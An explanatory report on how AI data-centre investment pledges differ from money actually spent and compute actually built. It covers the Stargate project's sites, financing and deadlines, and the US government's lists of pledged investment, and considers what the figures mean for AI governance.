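# Whether AI compute spending and investment pledges matter for AI governance

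## What an AI investment figure can count

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train and run their systems on specialised chips, often hundreds of thousands of them, in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling they need. Since 2025 companies and governments have announced data-centre investments in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The best known is Stargate, a $500 billion project that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched with several partners. Politicians and executives cite such sums as proof of a race between countries or companies, and argue that rules must not slow their own side.

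A government that hears its rivals are investing hundreds of billions in AI learns rather little from the figure alone. The sum may represent machines that are already running or a number that a chief executive mentioned at a dinner, and it may include wages and television programmes. Whether the government should regulate differently depends on which of these the sum represents, and on whether spending affects safety or control at all.

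Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, or the chips that supply it. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Guidance is a company's forecast to investors of what it will spend in a coming period. Managers can revise it, as Alphabet, Google's parent company, did when it raised its forecast for 2025 from $75 billion to as much as $93 billion, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, a review of that year's projects. A pledge is a public statement of intent to invest that no contract enforces. A contractual commitment is a signed obligation to buy or lease something later, which the company discloses in its accounts.

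### From announcement to operation

Take an invented data centre that costs $10 billion, chips included. It goes through five stages, and a different figure appears at each.

| Stage | Figure that appears | Who publishes it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | "$10 billion investment" | The company, or the state or city that hosts the site | A pledge; nobody can enforce it |
| Financed | $8 billion of bonds and loans, $2 billion of the company's own cash | The developer, its banks, the financial press | Binds the lenders once they sign, on conditions |
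| Contracted | $3.2 billion of building work, $6.8 billion of chips and networks, signed order by order | The company's accounts, in a total for all its projects | Legally binding; leaving costs money |
| Paid for | $4 billion in the first year, $6 billion over the next two | The company's accounts, inside its total capex | The money has gone |
| Operating | 65 megawatts of computers at first, 260 in the end | The company, permit files, analysts with satellite images | A physical fact |

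The order can vary. A lender may want a signed tenant before it lends, and a rich company may start with its own cash and bring in investors later.

Announced figures change the most. The City of El Paso's *Meta Takes Major Steps Toward Building Hyperscale Data Center in El Paso* (2023) put the cost of Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, at an estimated $800 million. In October 2025 Meta's figure was $1.5 billion. The reporter Echo Wang noted that this was the company's own money for the current phase, although Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025) described a site that "can scale to 1GW". Five months later Meta raised the figure to more than $10 billion, with an opening in 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). Each figure may have been an honest estimate at the time, but they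 covered different amounts of construction. An official who logged all three as separate investments would have counted the first phase three times.

Financing gives a firmer number, because somebody else has to commit money. When the developer Related Digital announced a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, in 2025, the estimated cost was $7 billion. By the time the project secured financing in April 2026, the cost was $16 billion, and Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds for it. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) reports no explanation from the developer for the difference. Talks about financing are not binding. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports that in December 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl Capital withdrew from negotiations over a $10 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Meta's El Paso site reached the financing stage late, when Meta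 announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock to develop it.

The company then signs contracts to carry out the plan. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* reports a commitment of more than $50 billion for a much larger Meta site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and contracts with local companies worth more than $1.6 billion. The smaller figure covers signed contracts, but not all of Meta's, because it leaves out chip orders and contractors from elsewhere. A signed lease on a building that is not yet ready, which accountants call a lease not yet commenced, also belongs at this stage. The tenant has promised to pay the rent, but its balance sheet does not yet show the debt.

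Companies report their payments as capital expenditure (capex), usually as a single total for the whole company, so an outsider can rarely tell how much went to a particular site. In official statistics, US spending on data-centre construction was over $2.4 billion a month in January 2026. According to Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?*, this figure covers only the physical structures and excludes the servers, which can be much of the cost.

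A paid-for data centre can still stand idle. *Data-Center Buildout* mentions two facilities in Silicon Valley that were unused because the local utilities could not connect them to the grid. A developer's delivery date for a building is the day the tenant gets the keys, and the computers come on later, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centres using satellite images and permits. Among the sites Epoch AI followed for *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A government that reacts to an announcement is therefore reacting to machines that may be years away or may never be installed.

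### Why adding the figures misleads

Apple's pledges to the American economy show most of the difficulties. Apple (2018) promised a contribution of $350 billion over five years, Apple (2021) promised $430 billion over five, and Apple (2025) promised more than $500 billion over four. The sum is $1.28 trillion. But if each period began with its announcement, the three periods total fourteen years and span only about eleven, so the sum counts the overlapping years twice.

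Not all of Apple's latest pledge is new money. The 2021 pledge works out at $86 billion a year and the 2025 pledge at $125 billion. At the earlier rate, Apple would have spent $344 billion over the same four years, so about $156 billion of the 2025 pledge is an increase, some of it inflation. (This assumes that Apple kept the 2021 pledge.) A good part of the $500 billion also has nothing to do with data centres. Apple includes its work with thousands of suppliers, direct employment, corporate offices and Apple TV+ productions in 20 states. Some of this spending is useful to the places that receive it, but items such as television production don't add compute.

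Meta's pledge to spend over $600 billion in the United States by 2028 is more closely tied to AI, though it also covers what the company calls "workforce expansion", according to w.media's *Meta to invest over US$ 600 billion in AI data centers*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, first gave the number at a White House dinner. Engadget's *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US* recalls that a live microphone then caught him telling President Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." The remark suggests that his audience influenced the figure. It does not show that the figure is false, and Meta later confirmed it in writing.

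Investment can also be double counted when a project has several partners. In Saline Township, Related Digital develops the campus, Oracle will own the hardware, OpenAI will use it, and bondholders supply most of the money. Any of them could announce the same $16 billion. The governor of Louisiana cites more than $150 billion of new investment in his state, and Meta's $50 billion is presumably counted in both that total and Meta's $600 billion.

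Suppliers' sales figures count the same payments as their customers' spending figures. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which designs many of the chips in AI data centres, had $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Much of that revenue is its customers' capex. Some customers can buy Nvidia's equipment only with its financial backing, an arrangement known as vendor financing. If Nvidia invests a billion dollars in a customer that spends it on Nvidia chips, the same billion can be counted as Nvidia's investment, the customer's capex and Nvidia's revenue.

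### Gigawatts, chips and the price of a data centre

Because dollar figures can count such different things, analysts often measure a data centre by its electricity. A site with a capacity of one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), can draw about as much power as a million American homes. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and losses. IT power is the part that reaches the computers, storage and network equipment. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies it by 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

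Companies do not always specify whether they mean IT power or facility power. The developer of a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 GW, while Epoch AI estimates the campus's facility power at about 2 GW. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers total 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

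Power in turn is only a rough guide to compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Hence a third unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calculates it as

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

where the divisor is the H100's own peak rate for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI training. Google's data centre in Omaha shows how far money and compute can part company. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at 237 MW of IT power, 199,000 H100-equivalents and $9.0 billion in September 2026, and projects 395 MW, 904,000 H100-equivalents and $15.0 billion for the third quarter of 2028. The cost would rise by two thirds and the compute by a factor of four and a half. All of these are estimates, most of them inferred from cooling equipment and chip sales.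 By Epoch AI's own reckoning, its figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

The most often quoted price is $50 billion per gigawatt, a figure Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, gave in October 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, he included land, power systems, the building, computing equipment, networking, storage and cooling, so the figure covers the chips. Nvidia sells those chips, and Huang's estimates have varied. In June he had put the price at $50 to $60 billion and said it would soon be $80 to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026).

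Epoch AI's December 2026 estimate is lower, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, again including chips. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works for $12 billion. The total is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's November 2025 estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The research firm Bernstein's estimate rose, from about $35 billion in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) to $47 billion for a site with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, as reported by 許 in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. Bernstein's later estimate assumes 3,557 racks of about 220 kilowatts each, or 0.78 GW, so its gigawatt appears to measure facility power. If so, it exceeds Epoch AI's comparable figure by about $17 billion, rather than the $9 billion suggested by the IT power figure. Epoch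 AI applies the same cost per watt to every site regardless of its chips, which would hide some of the cost differences between chip generations.

A rough price per gigawatt is enough to check an announced investment figure. Meta's Louisiana site is to have 5 GW of IT capacity for "more than $50 billion", or about $10 billion per gigawatt. El Paso also works out at about $10 billion per gigawatt, and Saline Township, at $16 billion for 1.4 GW of facility power, at a little over $11 billion. All three are close to what Epoch AI allows for construction alone, so the announced sums probably leave out most or all of the chips. At $38 billion per gigawatt with chips, the full Louisiana site would cost about $190 billion, which shows that an announced figure can also be far too low. For the invented data centre, $10 billion would buy about 260 MW of IT power if it covered chips. If it covered only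 land and buildings, the site could hold about 830 MW, but its owner would still need nearly $22 billion for the equipment.

### How spending could bear on governance

AI governance covers the rules and institutions that determine who may build and use AI systems, and on what terms. It includes legislation, technical standards, export controls on chips, external tests and audits, international agreements, and AI companies' own safety policies. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties. The threshold is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer.

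One way spending could matter for AI governance is by speeding up development. The compute used to train the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had doubled every year. If more compute brings more capable models sooner, legislators and testers have less time to prepare for each one.

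Heavy spending on compute could also leave less time for safety work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt site earns about $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay would postpone $10 billion of revenue. Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in a high estimate, but a company with large debts and expensive chips still has a reason to shorten its tests.

People could use investment figures to argue against regulation, whether or not anyone has spent the money. Investment announcements often come with race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country or company must win, usually to justify a policy. Louisiana's governor, for example, said the Meta site was "positioning our nation to compete and lead globally".

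Spending could also create assets that regulators can see and reach. A large data centre needs permits and a lot of electricity, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. However, Epoch AI adds that outsiders often do not know who is using the chips inside.

These effects would begin at different stages. People can cite an investment in an argument as soon as it is announced, and debt burdens a company from the day it borrows. Training a model requires running machines, and an inspector needs at least a building site to visit.

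## The Stargate project: $500 billion announced, and what has been built

On 21 January 2025, President Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to announce a new company that would invest "$500 billion at least" in American AI infrastructure (quoted in Just Security). He offered the project regulatory help the same day, promising to use emergency declarations to speed up its power supply.

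OpenAI's written version, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), was more cautious. OpenAI wrote that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin "deploying $100 billion immediately". Four founders would supply the equity: OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners were still looking for sites beyond the first, and nothing in the statement obliged anybody to reach $500 billion.

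People now usually quote a third number, 10 GW, which does not appear in the January statement. By July 2025, when OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 GW, Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape* already measured progress against a "10 GW commitment", and in September the partners dated that commitment to January. If $500 billion buys 10 GW, a gigawatt costs $50 billion, the same figure that Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave in October 2026.

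### The first money

The founders had not promised enough of their own money to cover even the immediate $100 billion. Two days after the launch, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion for a 40 per cent stake in the company, and that Oracle and MGX would commit $7 billion each. Those commitments total $52 billion, about a tenth of the full pledge, so lenders and outside investors would have to provide the rest. The report doesn't show that any founder had paid.

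The building work in Texas had also started before the announcement. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* identified it as probably Oracle's project in Abilene, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe. Epoch AI dates the start of construction there to the second quarter of 2024, at least six months before the White House event, so the first Stargate data centre would probably have gone ahead without Stargate.

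In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the project had not started and that the venture had raised none of the money for its $500 billion budget. Yet JPMorgan Chase had agreed in May to lend $2.3 billion for the Abilene site, and Oracle had begun to deliver Nvidia equipment there in June. All of this can be true, because a separate venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and a third investor was developing Abilene. "Stargate" has become a name for data centres that several companies build for OpenAI. Each data centre has its own owners and loans, so any one company's accounts would leave out most of the activity.

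### Ten gigawatts under contract

In September 2025 the partners brought journalists to the half-finished Abilene campus and announced five more sites. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reported that these would bring the project to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Three of the sites came under the July agreement with Oracle, worth more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 GW.

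Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI needed partners because chips make up a very large share of the cost. OpenAI could not easily pay for them in advance, he said, because its revenue arrives over the months in which customers use them. He wanted to "pay as we go", as customers of a cloud service do, which means that someone else has to buy the chips first.

At the same event the partners promised to reach 10 GW and $500 billion by the end of 2025. They must have meant signed contracts, since nobody could build that much in three months. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached 10 GW, ahead of its 2029 target. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, which was not one of Stargate's founders. That month Epoch AI estimated that 0.6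 GW was running at the Stargate sites.

Official records can also blur the difference between what has been pledged and what has been built. *The Stargate Project* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, describes "an investment commitment of $500 billion over four years". The entry, dated 28 April 2026, eleven days after Epoch AI's survey, lists nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, though it also mentions that Abilene is operating. An official who used the sums in such a database to compare countries would be comparing pledges.

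### What stands at the seven sites

The capacities (in facility power) and starting dates below come from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey. The last column adds any later news.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Operating; Oracle calls it nearly complete (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Under construction; power permit granted (November 2026) |
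| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Under construction; dispute over power delays (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Foundations (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Foundations (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Some land cleared (April 2026) |

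Abilene is the only site that provides any compute. Oracle said in March 2026 that two of Abilene's eight buildings were fully operational and that the other six were due by the middle of the year. Epoch AI counted four operational buildings in April. By 1 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the campus at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the only known AI data centres with more IT power are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses.

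Oracle also says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at Abilene. The first site was therefore enough to train one of the most advanced models, so a regulator worried about what such models can do should not be much reassured that other sites are unbuilt.

In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a planned expansion of the Abilene campus of about 600 MW, and the press gave several reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) mentions failed negotiations over finance and a winter storm that knocked out the liquid cooling in several buildings. It also cites a report in The Information that the extra power was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling better chips. OpenAI said it preferred to put the capacity elsewhere. Headlines called the project cancelled, and Oracle replied that the reports were "false and incorrect".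 According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle insisted that the existing campus was on schedule and that it had finished leasing the separate 4.5 GW, but neither claim contradicted the news that the expansion had been dropped.

The companies could walk away from the expansion lease because they had never finalised it. Microsoft has since joined Crusoe to develop 900 MW next door, so the amount of compute America will have may not have changed, even though OpenAI's plan shrank.

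The Shackelford County campus will generate its own electricity from gas, but its first permit covered only 709 MW, less than half of what it needs. Texas then stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state issued a new permit on 19 November 2026 for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. Oracle immediately announced that the site was "fully permitted" and that it expected the handover of Nvidia's newest racks within weeks. Construction had been under way for more than a year before the developer had permission to power the full campus.

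### The Ohio lease

OpenAI signed the largest Stargate-era contract in August 2026, after Epoch AI's survey. It is a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build on the grounds of a former uranium plant. The 10 GW figure that headlines gave for the data centre refers to at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines to serve it.

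SoftBank's results presentation in November listed the same campus at 8 GW of IT power, according to Mynavi News (2026). The two figures are consistent, because Epoch AI's multipliers of 1.2 to 1.4 convert 8 GW of IT power to 9.6 to 11.2 GW of facility power. Pike County alone would thus need about as much electricity as all seven earlier sites combined.

The Pike County capacity will take much longer to come online, though. At the end of September SoftBank was still preparing for construction. The first 800 MW should start up in 2028, and building will continue until 2032, well beyond the four years of the original pledge. Adding Pike County to Stargate's total without giving its dates would make the project look about twice as large but hide the longer timeline.

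SoftBank has already lost money on its preparations for American data centres. It paid suppliers $9.5 billion in advance because it expected a shortage of generating equipment. It then changed its purchasing plans and recorded a loss of about $3.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Mynavi News reports that $2.9 billion of this was a write-down of the advance payments and that SoftBank said the loss related to projects other than Pike County. SoftBank did receive a right to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on later purchases.

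### How much of the pledge has become machines

At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 0.6 GW running in April 2026 represents $30 billion, or 6 per cent of the pledge after 15 months. That share depends heavily on the assumed cost per gigawatt. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the Abilene campus more directly, at $15.6 billion when it was half built and had 412 MW of IT power. Its November estimate for the whole campus is $31.2 billion.

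| Price used | April 2026: 0.6 GW | November 2026: 1.2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene itself | $15.6 billion (3%) | $31.2 billion (6%) |
| Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per GW | $25 billion (5%) | $49 billion (10%) |
| $50 billion per GW | $30 billion (6%) | $60 billion (12%) |
| Project Jupiter's $75 billion per GW | $45 billion (9%) | $90 billion (18%) |

The percentages in brackets are shares of $500 billion. None of the sums is a record of payments. They leave out the steel, engines and chips that the partners have already bought for the unfinished sites, so actual spending is higher. They also include all of Abilene, although Crusoe had started it before Stargate existed.

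The last row covers Project Jupiter, the Doña Ana County site, which has an investment figure of $165 billion. In April, Epoch AI estimated that the site will have 2.2 GW of facility power, while its fuel cells could generate up to 2.45 GW. That works out to $75 billion per gigawatt of facility power or $67 billion per gigawatt of generating capacity, far more than anyone else's price.

The $165 billion comes from a request for industrial revenue bonds, which in this case are a way of reducing taxes. The county formally buys the campus and leases it back to the company for up to 30 years. As Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt* explains, the company then pays no property tax, because the county owns the land, and can buy equipment free of state sales tax. STACK Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Investing in Dona Anas Future* (2025) assures residents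 that the county spends nothing and takes on no debt, and that the project will make fixed payments in place of taxes for 30 years. (STACK, which Blue Owl owns, is the developer.)

STACK describes the sum as private investment "over the life of the project". The county's lawyer likewise told the commissioners that the company expected to invest that much during the term of the bonds, according to The Bond Buyer's *Bonds approved by New Mexico county for data center*. AI chips become outdated in far less than 30 years, so the figure presumably includes replacements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus will have cost $66.3 billion by the end of 2028, when it will have 1.75 GW of IT power. At Epoch AI's general prices, about $21 billion of that would pay for land, buildings and utilities and $45 billion for equipment. The remaining $99 billion would be enough to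 replace the equipment about twice. A company that wants tax relief on all its future purchases also has a reason to ask for a high limit.

So Jupiter's figure is poor evidence that a gigawatt costs $75 billion to build. The relevant range for November 2026 is 6 to 12 per cent.

### Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that AI companies increasingly use data centres that other firms own, and that the leases and separate project companies can hide who is liable for what. In Project Jupiter, for example, OpenAI is the final customer and pays Oracle for computing. Oracle owns the chips and rents the buildings for 18 years, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks power and data-centre projects. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project through STACK. If land, buildings and utilities cost $21 billion, lenders would have to lend about $18 billion.

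If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would lose its revenue from the site but still owe the rent. *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances and must pay the cost of the debt. Oracle could rent the computers to somebody else if other customers still wanted them at a good price. Blue Owl and the lenders would be in trouble only if Oracle could not pay either.

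The lengths of the contracts add to Oracle's risk. Its agreement with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, while the Jupiter lease lasts 18 years. If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would have to find other uses for the buildings for more than a decade.

Oracle has already tried to limit its costs. In September 2026 it sent Blue Owl's subsidiary a notice of force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party from an obligation because of events beyond its control. Oracle cited a possible delay in the power supply, which the contract makes its responsibility. If the notice stands, Oracle can keep paying the lower rent that applies during development, and the full rent will start later but run for as long as planned. Blue Owl says the financial commitments haven't changed. Oracle says Jupiter remains on schedule for 2028. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive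 New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle also says it is not leaving the project. The notice casts some doubt on the 2028 date, although Oracle may simply be protecting itself early.

On 20 November Oracle announced that its contract with OpenAI was "fully funded". CNA reported that Oracle had just raised $20 billion, about half by selling shares and half by borrowing. Oracle added that the financing it had earlier outlined to investors, which includes vendor financing, was in place. The announcement addresses investors' doubts that Oracle could afford to build the data centres, but does not show that OpenAI can afford to rent them. More of Oracle's own money, and its creditors' money, now depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

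The risks are divided differently at SoftBank's sites. In the business model that SoftBank presented in November, it provides the building and the power equipment, and the tenant brings the computers. This conflicts with Epoch AI's statement in April, based on announcements from 2025, that SoftBank would own the hardware in Milam County and Lordstown. Under SoftBank's model, OpenAI, which has signed for 15 years in Milam County and 20 in Pike County, would have to find or borrow the money for the chips, the most expensive part.

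SoftBank plans to borrow through separate project companies with non-recourse loans. If a project fails, its lenders can take the project's assets but generally cannot claim repayment from SoftBank. SoftBank would lose its equity, and the lenders would own a large building with no tenant. In Pike County, the lenders are relying on Nvidia as well as OpenAI, because Nvidia has agreed to absorb part of that loss, reportedly up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its value.

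These contracts matter for governance because they are hard to leave. OpenAI could drop the Abilene expansion at little cost. But once it has signed a long lease, it owes rent even while it holds back a model, and Oracle, SoftBank and their lenders need OpenAI to keep selling.

### OpenAI's own totals

Stargate's $500 billion is separate from OpenAI's plans for its own compute spending, which have changed several times. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its next total was about $600 billion through 2030. In 2026 OpenAI raised that to $750 billion, according to Inc. Russia, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

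The total fell by more than half, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, but the two figures cover different periods. Altman's $1.4 trillion works out to $175 billion a year. If the later plans cover the five years from 2026 to 2030, they come to $120 billion and $150 billion a year. On that reading, OpenAI cut its planned annual spending by about a third and then restored roughly half of the cut. The kind of promise also changed, from commitments, some no firmer than letters of intent, to spending plans that OpenAI can revise again.

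Adding any of these totals to Stargate's $500 billion would count much of the same computing twice, because OpenAI pays Oracle to use chips that Oracle buys for Stargate.

The first large project under the $750 billion plan is Project Camellia, a campus in Georgia that will draw at least 3.2 GW from the local utility. The utility expects to add that power between 2028 and 2032. The project's stated cost is $20 billion, or a little over $6 billion per gigawatt. That is far too little to include chips, so OpenAI's announced figures do not all cover the same costs either.

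### The January 2029 deadline

The four years that began with the White House announcement end in January 2029. By November 2026, 45 per cent of the way through, the partners had about 12 per cent of the 10 GW in operation. To finish all seven sites on time, they would have to add roughly 8 GW in 26 months, more than five times their average monthly pace since the announcement. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that OpenAI's rivals build faster and for less.

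The average of past months probably understates the future pace, however, because only one site could have produced anything for most of that period. Six are now under way. Crusoe needed about two and a half years to take Abilene from the start of construction to 1.2 GW. If the sites in Milam County, Port Washington and Saline Township take as long, they will be ready in 2028. The two largest, in Shackelford and Doña Ana counties, would need about four years or more at Abilene's rate and would finish in 2029 or 2030, unless their developers put up more buildings at once, which they may well do. Epoch AI concluded in April that there was still enough time to finish by 2029.

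The schedule has almost no room for delay. Epoch AI expected five of the seven sites to finish in the last quarter of 2028, just before the deadline, and Oracle has since formally warned of a possible delay at the largest of them. The incoming governor of Texas wants to pause permits for data centres. Stargate seems likely to reach several gigawatts by January 2029 and the full 9 GW some time after that.

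The partners may be further from their spending target than from their capacity target. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, all seven sites would cost around $280 billion, or somewhat more if they have their own power plants. The partners could therefore build nearly everything planned at these sites and still spend some $200 billion less than they announced.

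## Government lists of pledged investment in the United States and Europe

In April 2025 the White House opened a web page listing countries and companies that had announced investments in the United States since President Trump returned to office. Stargate's $500 billion is one of its many entries. Trump usually claims a total about twice as large as the page's.

In May 2025, Trump claimed "close to $10 trillion" in investments, but the entries on the White House's list added up to $5.1 trillion, according to PolitiFact's *Has Donald Trump secured $10 trillion in investments for U.S.?* (Czopek and Jacobson, 2025). By December he was claiming $18 to $22 trillion, while the White House page showed $9.6 trillion (Jacobson and Karmia, 2025, *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments*). The White House did not answer Jacobson and Karmia's questions. In July 2026, Trump's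 figure was $19.2 trillion and the page's was $10.6 trillion (Dale, 2026, *Fact check*). Mint's *Trump's US investment tracker* gives a total of $11.3 trillion for October 2026. On 1 December, Trump said that about $22 trillion was being invested "right now".

In October the list had 277 entries, but 26 of them made up 78 per cent of the total. Nine were deals with countries, totalling $5.77 trillion, and 17 were technology and AI commitments, totalling $3.07 trillion. A mistake about any of the biggest entries can therefore shift the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

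### What Bloomberg took out

Bloomberg Economics, the financial news company's research arm, reviewed the list in November 2025, when it stood at $9.6 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *Seeing Fact vs Fiction in Trump Investment Claims* (2025) reports that $7 trillion of the pledges for the 137 projects could count as real investment. The breakdown below comes from *Trump's $18 Trillion Fantasy*, an article by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes tariffs.

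| Part of the list | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Not investment | $2.6 trillion | Trade targets, promises to buy American goods, routine business expenses |
| Company pledges related to AI | $2.9 trillion | Largely data centres |
| Other company pledges | $0.6 trillion | Drug plants and other industries |
| Foreign pledges with no stated use | $2.5 trillion | Projects to be named later |
| Foreign promises of investment funds | $0.9 trillion | Money that may be set aside for future projects |
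| Foreign pledges for specific projects | $0.13 trillion | Identified projects |

The first row is the $2.6 trillion that Bloomberg removed. If Qatar buys aircraft from Boeing, an American company makes a sale, but Qatar has not invested in the United States. Qatar's $1.2 trillion entry is for an "economic exchange", and CBS News points out that the two governments did not specify how much of it Qatar would spend, or when. India's $500 billion began as a 2030 target for annual two-way trade, so American purchases of Indian goods seem to count towards it. The New Republic's *Trump’s Major Claim During SOTU Hit With Humiliating Fact-Check* (2026) puts such trade promises at $2.27 trillion. The rest of the $2.6 trillion is presumably routine expenses such as staff training.

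The remaining $7 trillion is still a generous figure, because it totals what companies and governments have pledged, with no allowance for pledges they will not keep. More than $250 billion of the list was announced or planned before Trump took office. Bloomberg also warned that many entries belong to "overlapping multi-company projects", which made it hard to tell how much the White House had double-counted. Less than 4 per cent of the foreign money was tied to a specific project.

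AI accounts for 83 per cent of the company pledges. The Cato Institute accepts that this spending is real but argues that tariffs did not cause it, because the imported equipment that American data centres depend on is largely exempt from tariffs. If that is right, the AI pledges are the most believable on the list and the least attributable to Trump's trade policy.

The law firm Steptoe later analysed the Department of Commerce's total of $9.49 trillion in a similar way. Steptoe's *The Economic Risks Behind the US$10 Trillion Investment Deals* classifies $4.52 trillion as purchase orders and other activity that is not investment from abroad, and $850 billion as corporate spending that the administration credits to its own policies. That leaves at most $4.12 trillion, of which only $217.7 billion, about 5 per cent, is new spending officially connected to named projects. This is more than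 the $128 billion Bloomberg found. Some of the foreign pledges may have become more definite between the two analyses, but the analyses also used different lists and definitions.

### How Goldman Sachs reached $30 billion

In mid-May 2025, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated how much the announcements would actually add to American investment. The BBC's *The reality behind Trump's incredible investment claims* gives the estimate as about $134 billion, or as little as $30 billion after further deductions. The BBC presents these figures as one-off totals, but Brown (2025), in *A Multitrillion-Dollar Wave of Investment?*, reports them as additions to gross domestic product (GDP) in each of the next few years. If the effect lasted four years, the higher estimate would total about $540 billion, or 9 per cent of the more than $6 trillion that companies and countries had pledged by mid-May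 2025. The lower estimate would total $120 billion, or 2 per cent.

The higher figure already leaves out most of the pledged money, because the analysts counted only specific projects. They reduced it to $30 billion by first excluding investments backed by foreign governments, which had named far too few projects to account for the sums they promised. They then made deductions for the risk that some projects might fail and for projects that companies would have built anyway.

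Suppose a company announces a $10 billion factory. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the company builds it, the expected spending is $7 billion. If there was also an even chance that the company would have built it without any encouragement from the government, only $3.5 billion of that is extra. (These percentages are invented; the published accounts of Goldman's work don't give the ones it used.)

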